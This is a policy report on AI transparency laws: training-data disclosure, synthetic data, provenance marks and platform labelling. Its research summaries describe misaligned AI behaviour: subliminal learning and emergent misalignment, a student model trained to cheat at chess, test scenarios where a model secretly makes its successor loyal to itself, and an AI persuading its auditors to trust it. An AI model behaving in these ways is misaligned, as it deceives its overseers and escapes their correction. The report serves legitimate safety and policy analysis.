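A developer could meet AB 2013's requirement on data cleaning by writing that it "filtered data to improve quality and safety". That sentence could describe the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance*, Anthropic's weaker one, or the classifier that made things slightly worse. The law doesn't require the developer to report which hazards it looked for, how much data it removed, or how this affected the model.

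The European question about illegal content covers child abuse images, but most virology papers are legal, so a provider could leave its biosecurity filtering out of the summary. The European duty also may not apply to a model that handles only DNA or proteins, since such a model may not count as general-purpose.

A description of the data itself is unlikely to fill this gap, because the dangerous part can be tiny. Suppose a developer collected 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each that contained practical advice on modifying dangerous viruses, and included them in a training set of 15 trillion tokens:

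(10,000 × 1,000) / 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00007%

Developers may give the size of their data as a range, so this developer could add or remove the 10,000 documents without changing its summary. Listing the largest websites would not help much either, because a few obscure sites could have supplied all of the documents.

The percentage may also understate how much the documents matter. Developers often repeat specialised material in the final phase of training, as O'Brien and colleagues did, so a model can be trained on a small dataset many times. The small share can mislead a reader of the summary, but it doesn't affect a filter, which checks documents one at a time.

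A summary can therefore reveal more about hazardous data if it describes the filter. It could list the kinds of hazard the developer looked for, the share of documents the filter removed, and how often it missed harmful documents in a sample of the real data. It could also compare models trained with and without the filter. Training a frontier model twice would be too expensive, but a developer could compare smaller models, as both teams did.

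In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filter worked. Anthropic published its experiment the same month, showing that a leading company can publish much of this. But companies can choose which experiments to publish, whereas a legal duty would make them report on the filters they used for the models they sell.

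### Could the details help someone misuse a model?

Developers can reasonably object to publishing everything. If a company named the papers it had removed because they were too useful for making weapons, it would show people which papers to read. Describing exactly what a model didn't know might also help an attacker, who could then fine-tune it on the missing subject. OpenAI gave safety as one reason for saying so little about GPT-4's data, and that is a good reason to withhold this kind of detail.

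Thiel ran into the same difficulty with LAION-5B. The datasets were in repositories that recorded every change, so deleting only the abuse links would have created a public list of them. LAION instead removed about 65 million entries, nearly all of them unrelated to child abuse, so anyone who compares the old and new versions finds the abuse links mixed in with millions of others. LAION also published the number of matches and described its method without listing any of the links.

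O'Brien and colleagues took a similar approach to biology. They released their models and the code for their filter but withheld the documents it had removed. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* explains that they could be fairly open because they were working with a substitute for dangerous knowledge. A company filtering truly dangerous material would need to be more careful and might also have to keep its search terms secret.

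The developer could still publish the broad category and share of documents it removed, along with the change in test scores. For example, it could report that a filter for biological weapons material removed 2% of documents and cut the model's advantage over guessing by a third. An attacker would gain very little from this, but a biosecurity specialist could infer that the model probably retained much of the knowledge and that the developer shouldn't rely on the filter alone.

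Some results would be risky to publish even without listing any sources. If a developer admitted that its filter had missed most documents about one particular pathogen, people with bad intentions might choose that model. The developer could report the weakness confidentially to a regulator and publish it later if it fixed the problem. Security researchers often handle software flaws this way. LAION complained that Stanford hadn't done so, because LAION learned of Stanford's audit from a Bloomberg journalist one day before the report came out.

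The objection is much weaker against the summaries developers publish now. Knowing that a company trained on "publicly available data", or that its measures against illegal content "may include" automated classifiers, wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. Developers could say far more about their filters without coming close to helping an attacker.

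## Does disclosure of synthetic data and data sources help explain how models behave?

A model can acquire a trait from data that shows no sign of it, so filtering documents by their content can miss the source. A model can also start behaving badly in general after training on one narrow task. To explain such behaviour, researchers need to know where the data came from and, if it is synthetic, which model produced it. For synthetic data, AB 2013 requires developers to report only whether they used synthetic data generation. The European template also has a field for the models that generated the data. This gives researchers a place to start, but is seldom enough to explain a model's behaviour.

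### Traits that spread through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described what they called *subliminal learning*. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and ask it to continue short lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never receives the instruction. When the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

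Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation depends on the two models starting with the same parameters. In that case, training one to imitate the other on any task tends to make it more like the other in general. In their experiments, the preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Owls*.

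Later work suggests that a shared base model helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small student models on number lists. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any control student did, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both initial parameters and the order of training data, only 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found that the signal was largely specific to one model.

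But a shared base gave no consistent advantage when Tang and colleagues trained the student on a richer signal, the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. With this training, a preference passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Part of the reason is simply that those probabilities include the ones for animal names. In a related experiment, leaving the animal names out of the calculation sharply reduced the effect.

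Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, considered the whole phenomenon fragile. They found subliminal learning with some sizes of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters, but not with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison after choosing the best learning rate (roughly, the size of each adjustment) for each add-on, and the smallest add-ons then transferred the teacher's preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

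A second result from Nief and colleagues has held up better. They trained a Qwen model with its standard opening instruction. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when given that instruction and in about 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. Feng and colleagues tested their students under the same instruction they had used in training, so their results don't contradict this. An evaluator who doesn't know the training conditions could therefore miss a trait the model has.

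Dubiński and colleagues transferred more worrying traits than a fondness for owls. They fine-tuned a teacher to count letters and trained a student on its answers to unrelated requests, which raised the student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. They also steered a teacher towards cheating in a computer chess game and trained students on its number lists. Those students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The researchers adjusted the training to strengthen some of these effects, so the experiments show that such transfer is possible but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

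### Narrow training with broad effects

Subliminal learning requires a teacher model that has the trait, but *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, can start from a small set of bad examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave some malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate of malicious answers was 20% on eight questions Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

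OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), and also produced it by training models on AI-written bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Models trained on human-written data became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned. The team could reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code by training on about 200 harmless examples.

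Results for other models vary a good deal. Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the finding in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned in both training runs, and those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. In most cases, they could avoid misalignment by stopping the training early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the task. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found a decline in all four large model families it covered. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), one model's misalignment rate rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%, though the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on that model.

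*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows how easily such experiments can mislead. A few good examples seemed to realign its models almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. So the effect is real in some large models, but nobody can yet reliably predict it from a description of the data.

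Such a description could still help evaluators decide what to test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which models were trained on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After this training, the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 appeared aligned in standard tests, regardless of the share of insecure code. But when it was given an instruction about coding, it misbehaved more as that share increased. An evaluator who knew that a developer had trained a model on code of doubtful quality would know to test it in coding sessions as well as in ordinary conversation.

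An account of what the training examples teach a model to do would be more useful than a list of websites or subjects. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad answers in three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising. Misbehaviour spread more readily to other subjects than to other tasks. For instance, a model trained on bad financial tutoring would be more likely to misbehave when tutoring in medicine than when critiquing financial writing.

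AB 2013 comes close to requiring this, because a developer must describe how its datasets serve the system's purpose. But a developer could truthfully answer "to improve coding ability" whether the dataset contained secure or insecure code.

### What models learn from text about AI

A model's earlier training on general text also affects its conduct. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems either misbehaved or behaved well in high-stakes situations.

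They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and must choose between making it loyal to its developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in one set of questions but not the other. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Training data | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
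|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. The improvement on the second set of questions suggests that the model hadn't just memorised the right answers. Some of the benefit remained after the later training that turns the model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

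The evidence that bad examples do lasting harm is weaker. They made no difference on the second set of questions, and after the later training the model trained on them did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run of each kind, and a choice between two written options is a poor guide to what a more capable system would do when working alone.

A developer that ran this experiment would have to report its synthetic data under both laws, but neither law would require it to disclose how the documents portrayed AI, which is the most important fact. Naming the generators probably wouldn't help, because Tice and colleagues list one pool of generators for all the documents. The best and worst models in the table could therefore have almost identical disclosure entries.

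Someone could also tamper with the data on purpose, since a small number of planted documents can alter a model's behaviour.

### What researchers could infer from each law

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the content of the synthetic data mattered most. In subliminal learning, the model that generated the data matters more, because a list of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for owls looks the same as a list from any other teacher. A safety team could read every document and find nothing wrong. Askin and colleagues conclude that whether training on another model's output is safe depends on the teacher's alignment as well as the data's content.

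California doesn't require developers to disclose what the synthetic data contain, what generated them, or why they were needed, as AGORA's copy of the statute shows. The statute defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data that share "some of the statistical characteristics of the seed data". This definition fits invented patient records based on real ones, but a developer might argue that it doesn't cover a chatbot's answers to a list of questions.

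If a developer discloses under AB 2013 that it used synthetic data, a researcher learns that the model could have inherited a trait from another model, but not which one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed using it, so this disclosure doesn't distinguish between them. A developer's statement that it used none would be more informative, because a researcher could then consider inherited traits a less likely explanation. She still couldn't rule them out, since web pages in the training data may contain AI-generated text.

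Researchers can use the names of generating models disclosed under the EU template to investigate where a model's behavior came from. If a new model flatters its users, for example, they can check whether the named generator also does this and whether models trained on other generators' output do not. That pattern wouldn't prove that the flattery came through the synthetic data, but it would justify a closer look. If someone discovered a hidden fault in a popular generator, a regulator could also use the names to find the models trained on its output.

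But a model's name doesn't fully describe the teacher. In the owl experiment, the teacher was an ordinary model with a short instruction added, and a summary that named the model would be the same with or without that instruction. Fine-tuning creates a similar problem if the developer names only the original model. Outsiders also often can't tell whether the teacher and the new model share a base model.

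Some teacher models might not appear in the summary. Askin and colleagues studied a method in which the student writes its own text and the teacher only scores it. Misalignment still passed to the student, and more strongly than when the student trained on text the teacher wrote. A developer could plausibly claim that such a teacher didn't generate any training data. A more useful rule would cover every model that wrote, selected or scored the data, along with any special instructions or fine-tuning it received.

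Even that wouldn't let a researcher predict the result. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models to have about equally strong preferences for bears, but some passed on much less of the preference than others, depending on where the statements about bears appeared in their training documents. Feng and colleagues found that the same synthetic data could have almost no effect under one training method and a strong effect under another.

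Access to the data would allow a more direct investigation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that takes a dataset and finds an instruction that could have produced it. Given the owl data, it produced an instruction to be "passionately in love with" owls. Of the five other methods compared, one suggested bumblebees and none mentioned owls. An auditor could use such a method to look for traits nobody had thought to test for, but would need at least a sample of the data (level 2b), which neither law provides.

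### Marked output in later training sets

Developers also train on AI-generated material by accident, because they collect it from the web along with everything else. A developer that doesn't know it has such material can't report it. Provenance marks could help developers identify it. A developer could use California's hidden signal to leave an image, video or recording out of a training set or to note which system made it. For text, it would have to rely on the European marks. Developers would still miss files that have lost their marks.

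One reason to keep AI output out of training data is model collapse, the build-up of errors from one model to the next. The Assembly committee's jackrabbit example came from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. The models tended to lose rare material first. When they kept 10% of the original data at every step, the damage was minor.

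Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that the usual experiment is unrealistic because it throws away the old data each time. In practice, new AI-generated text joins the human text that is already there. They worked out the difference for a simple statistical model. If e is the error after the first round of training, the error after n rounds is:

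old data replaced: n × e

old data kept: at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × e, which is always less than 1.65 × e

If new synthetic data replace the old data, the error grows without limit, but if the old data stay in the mixture, it soon levels off. Experiments with language and image models showed the same pattern. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is less reassuring. In its mathematical model, even one synthetic example in a thousand could eventually stop a system from improving as its dataset grew.

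Complete collapse seems unlikely to be a major safety problem, because a developer would notice its model producing nonsense and wouldn't want to sell it. The gradual loss of rare material is harder to notice and could matter more, for instance if a model became less reliable about unusual illnesses. To judge that risk, a researcher would need to know how much of the data was synthetic and whether the developer had kept the human data. She can't learn either from a disclosure that the developer used synthetic data, or from the name of the tool that generated it.

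Watermarks can also help people trace AI-generated text after a developer has trained a model on it. Some watermarks work by slightly favouring certain words, and a model trained on the text comes to favour them too, though more weakly. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on example instructions and answers, only 5% of which were watermarked. They detected the watermark's influence on the model, and a signal that strong would appear by chance less than 1 time in 100,000.

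Detection would be harder if the watermarked text were a tiny part of a huge web collection, and the tester needs the watermark's secret key. The company that owns the generator would have that key, so it could check whether another developer had left the generator out of its European summary. This entry is one of the few that someone outside the developer might be able to test without seeing the training data.

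## Does marking AI-generated content help people judge what is real?

Lawmakers require marks on AI-generated images, video and audio mainly so that people can recognise them, though marks can also help developers sort their training data. The marks only partly help people recognise AI-generated content. In a recent test, four large platforms labelled about 60% of AI-generated uploads, but they miss most realistic fakes about subjects such as wars and politicians. In experiments, labels also made some falsehoods more believable, and they seem to do little to make persuasive text less convincing.

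### How an image gets its marks

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a realistic photograph of a flooded railway station and posts it on Instagram. OpenAI marks images from ChatGPT with both C2PA metadata, which is a signed record of the file's origin, and SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google developed.

OpenAI signs the image's metadata with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The metadata can name the tool that made the image and list later edits. But a screenshot does not preserve it, and a platform may lose it when re-encoding uploads, as *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out.

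SynthID makes tiny changes to the picture itself that people can't see but software can detect. It can therefore survive a screenshot, though it carries less information than the metadata. EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, warns that heavy compression or editing can still make the watermark unreadable. Meta uses a different watermark. EBU cites a Reuters analysis from July 2026 in which Meta's detector missed some of the company's own images after they were cropped.

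Ordinary detectors, or classifiers, can identify AI-generated content without a mark by using statistical traces that generators tend to leave. Nvidia introduced one for newsrooms in summer 2026. But classifiers make mistakes, particularly with generators they weren't trained to recognise. A valid signature is stronger evidence, because a genuine photograph is very unlikely to carry an OpenAI signature identifying it as AI-made.

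In May 2026, OpenAI released a public tool that checks images for provenance marks. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it added audio in July and announced on 5 October that it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU. If the tool finds no mark, the file may still be AI-generated. It may have lost its marks, or it may come from an older OpenAI model or another company's model, according to OpenAI's *Content provenance*.

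Results also depend on the tool used. In five tests by NewsGuard, which monitors misinformation, Google's Gemini recognised every image from Google's own generator but did poorly with videos from OpenAI's Sora.

Some companies seemed to have no public detection tool even after the laws began to apply. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, surveyed 13 providers with the human rights organisation WITNESS in August 2026 and reported the results in *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven didn't appear to have a dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images from its own generator.

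### What platforms do with the marks

When the station picture reaches Instagram, the platform has to find a mark, decide whether to show a label, and put the label where people will see it. A year ago, platforms mostly failed at this. Reporters for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) posted one Sora video on eight platforms. All eight removed the C2PA metadata. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

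Indicator ran a larger test in October 2025, in which five platforms labelled only 169 of 516 AI-generated posts, or 33%. It tested again in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports some improvement on every platform except Instagram. Part of the problem was with the generators. Meta didn't seem to be adding C2PA metadata to files from its own AI site, although it helps to run the C2PA coalition. Labelling could work well when both the generator and the platform supported it. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models.

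The best evidence from after the laws took effect comes from Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), whose study *Drowning in AI Slop* has not yet been peer reviewed. On 21 September they used ten popular tools to make realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded all 17 files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos to YouTube as well. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

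| Platform | Labelled in March (Indicator) | Labelled in September (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

Instagram seemed to improve, though the two tests used different files, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. In September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, compared with only 15 of 105 images from the same three companies in March. TikTok, which says it checks for C2PA metadata, still labelled neither of the files from OpenAI.

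It's too early to credit the laws with this progress. AI systems already on the market have until December 2026 to meet the EU's marking duty, and California's duties for platforms don't start until 2027. YouTube had also introduced its own detection system in May. Still, some companies may have improved their marking to prepare for the deadlines.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts where they could, to see which marks had survived. The platforms had removed most of the metadata, but Google's and OpenAI's tools could still detect their own signals. So if someone saves the station picture from Instagram and sends it to a friend, the friend will probably get a picture with an invisible watermark but no label.

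Upload tests measure how platforms label AI content when nobody tries to hide its origin. Rijsbosch and colleagues instead studied real posts, collecting 10,722 in late August with sensitive search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump" as well as terms about AI. They examined 500 by hand. Among the 400 found with the sensitive terms, they identified 43 deepfakes, which the EU defines as realistic AI-generated or AI-altered content that would falsely appear authentic. The platforms had labelled 14 of the 43, or 33%.

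Because the sample had so few deepfakes, the true rate for such posts could plausibly be from about 20% to 48%. The researchers counted only content with clear signs of artificial origin, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Some of the posts were up to three years old, so we can't tell from this figure what the laws have changed. But unlabelled deepfakes are clearly reaching many people. The median deepfake in the sample had 160,000 views, and the team found fabricated war footage and fake clips hidden inside longer compilations.

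### How often would a viewer notice a label?

A label helps only if every earlier step works. The chance that an Instagram user notices a label on the flooded station might look like this:

| Step | Chance | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches Instagram with its marks intact | 70% | Hypothetical |
| Instagram labels it | 82% | Upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues |
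| The label is visible without opening the description | 60% | Labelled Instagram posts in the same study |
| The viewer notices the label | 50% | Hypothetical |

0.70 × 0.82 × 0.60 × 0.50 ≈ 17%

On these assumptions, about one viewer in six would notice. The estimate is rough, partly because the 82% comes from only 17 files, but it shows that the easiest thing to improve would be how labels are displayed. If Instagram put every label on the post itself, the chance of a viewer noticing would rise to 29%. TikTok labelled fewer uploads, but all its labels are directly visible, so the same hypothetical figures give it a 21% chance, slightly better than Instagram's current one in six. A law that governed how platforms display labels could therefore help even if detection didn't improve.

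### What a missing label means

Most images in an ordinary feed have no label, so viewers also need to know what to infer from that. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 images are AI-made, that platforms label 40% of those, and that they never label a genuine image by mistake. They would label 80 AI images and leave 120 unlabelled, along with 800 genuine ones. The chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made is then:

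120 / (120 + 800) ≈ 13%

Before checking for a label, the viewer should have put the chance that the image was AI-generated at 20%. The missing label lowers that chance to 13%, so it is weak evidence that the image is genuine. If platforms labelled 90% of AI images, the chance would fall to about 2%, and an unlabelled image would look fairly trustworthy.

But the remaining 2% could be the most dangerous images. People who want to deceive can run an open-weight model on their own computers without marking its output, or remove the marks from other models' output. A provider's legal duty does little to prevent either, and fraudsters are unlikely to obey a rule requiring them to disclose deepfakes. The European disclosure rule also exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which could cover a large share of social media users.

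Suppose that 20 of the 200 AI images are deliberate deceptions and that none of them gets a label. Before checking for a label, a viewer faces a 2% chance that an image is one of the 20. If platforms label 40% of the AI images, the chance for an unlabelled image rises to 2.2%, because they have labelled only harmless ones. If they label 90%, it rises to 2.4%. Labelling more AI images would make viewers more confident in unlabelled images without removing any of the deceptive ones.

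### How labels affect belief

Viewers who notice a label can still draw the wrong conclusion, because the label shows how an image was made, not whether the accompanying claim is true. A newspaper might illustrate a true story about a flood with an AI image, and a hoaxer might illustrate a false one with a real photograph of a different flood.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,354 people to test how labelling AI-generated images affects belief in true and false claims. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims shown with AI images. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims shown with labelled AI images. People seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging the claim.

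Psychologists had already found a similar problem, called the *implied truth effect*, with fact-checking warnings. When only some posts carry warnings, people trust the others more. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persisted even when researchers explained the labelling policy to participants, so a public information campaign might not fix it.

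This supports Senator Becker's argument for dropping the visible label from California's law. But dropping the requirement won't avoid the problem if platforms keep adding their own labels to some AI images and not others. In an experiment described in the same EEG paper, Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb profiles and described some as AI-written. That description lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles, and social media feeds also mix human and AI content.

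Labels can also make people too sceptical. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment in which a representative sample of British adults thought an article was less accurate when it had an AI label. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Altay and Gilardi found that labels reduced trust in news headlines even when the headlines were true or written by a person. Readers assumed that AI had written the whole text. A publisher that discloses a small use of AI may therefore lose more trust than it should.

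The evidence on whether labels reduce sharing and other engagement is mixed. Labels didn't affect engagement in an experiment by Gamage and colleagues, but Rijsbosch and colleagues cite other studies in which it fell. Creators add about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok, and they have a reason not to label their work if they expect to lose their audience by doing so.

Warnings are also a weak defence against vivid video. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. People watched a deepfake in which someone appeared to confess to a crime or moral transgression. Some first received an explicit warning that the video was fake, but it still influenced them. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, another team showed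 viewers a fake witness accusing someone of a crime and found that giving them further reasons to doubt the witness didn't make the warning more effective.

Labelling particular items is much better than telling everyone to be suspicious, even though the labels have side effects. In an experiment described in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people watched five videos after learning that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% picked just the one deepfake, about the rate expected from choosing one video at random. Nearly half picked more than one video, so many people doubted genuine footage.

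### Do labels make AI text less persuasive?

Labelling seems less promising for text meant to change people's minds. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author.

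The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Participants mostly believed the labels, but the AI label made almost no difference to how persuasive the arguments were. Support rose by 0.11 points more with the label than without it (95% confidence interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more). If the label did reduce persuasion, it probably removed less than a fifth of the effect. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

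The study's conditions were fairly favourable to AI persuasion. Few people had strong opinions on the policies, the researchers had corrected factual errors, and calling the model an "expert" may have reassured readers. Other experiments have had different results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research review, describes one in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they believed AI had written them. Labels may therefore help in some settings, but they are not reliable.

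AI systems are also becoming very good at persuasion. In the 2026 preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with several groups of people. Participants rated a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI system. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000.

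The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

AI had this advantage mainly because it could supply so much information quickly. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were also poor at noticing false claims, so a long list of plausible errors could persuade them. A label wouldn't help them tell which claims were false.

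Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But a political campaign that could reach voters the week before an election wouldn't need a lasting effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to AI, so their study can't show what disclosure would have done. Gallegos and colleagues tested disclosure, but only for a single message. These two studies therefore don't establish whether a label would make a long, fast conversation less persuasive.

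Unlike California's marking rules, the EU's cover text, but a hidden mark in a chat message helps the recipient only if software reads it and warns them. Article 50 separately requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. This requirement is more relevant to persuasion than marking is, though an influence operation could run its own model and ignore the rule.

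Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the risk that an AI system with harmful goals might persuade the people auditing it to trust it, which is closer to the central concerns of AI safety. A label would give these people no new information, because they already know they are dealing with AI.

### How marks can help without viewers noticing

Marks can be useful even if ordinary viewers never see them. For instance, signed metadata can help authenticate genuine content. If a news photographer's camera signs a picture when she takes it, her editor can check that nobody has altered it since. If a politician then claims the picture is fake, the newspaper can publish the signed original. This use of marking addresses the liar's dividend, and it doesn't rely on deceivers to cooperate, because honest photographers have their own reasons to preserve the record.

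However, a signature can't prove that a picture is truthful. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes a file's history from its authenticity, meaning whether it truthfully represents events. A camera would sign a photograph of a staged scene just as it would sign one of a real event. It would also be a mistake to treat unsigned footage as suspect, because most genuine footage has no signature yet and California's duty for camera makers doesn't begin until 2028.

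Platforms can also act on marks without showing them to users. They can check every upload automatically, then recommend AI-generated posts to fewer people or send suspicious ones to a moderator. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop the C2PA standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata and sometimes use it only internally. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this helps. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the EU's public database of moderation decisions but couldn't determine how much synthetic content the platforms had found or labelled.

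Platforms can also catch some unmarked fakes by using classifiers to detect AI-generated content. The share of YouTube posts with AI labels rose sharply among uploads from the third quarter of 2026, possibly because of YouTube's new detection system. But classifiers will sometimes label real footage as AI, which could discredit a true report of a war crime. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when their human-made work was labelled as AI. YouTube now lets creators remove labels applied by its new system, which corrects mistakes but also lets dishonest creators remove accurate labels.

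Investigators may benefit most from marks, since they have time to try several detection tools and know not to read much into a negative result. A positive result can show which company's system made a fake. California also requires the hidden signal to include the time and a unique identifier, which could help police ask the provider whose account produced the file. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* proposes also embedding information about the user in the content, though this could endanger the privacy of people who use AI legitimately. In a case like the Hong Kong video call, such a trace might help police find the fraudsters, but probably only after the company had lost its money.

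## Do these laws lead to stronger safety oversight or replace it?

So far, there is little evidence that these laws do either. The states that now regulate the most capable models built on a separate effort to prevent catastrophes, not on AB 2013. But none of their laws specifically requires developers to disclose information about training data, and California may have left this out partly because AB 2013 already covered it. In other industries, weak disclosure rules have sometimes led to stronger rules and sometimes been adopted instead of them.

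### Who sees what under other kinds of oversight

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of their duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AB 2013 can apply even to a small firm with a fine-tuned chatbot. All three frontier safety laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

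*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect unreleased models from theft and respond to incidents. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services, including regular summaries of the risks from models the developers use internally. AB 2013 doesn't cover such models.

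The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar but requires the framework to be detailed. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

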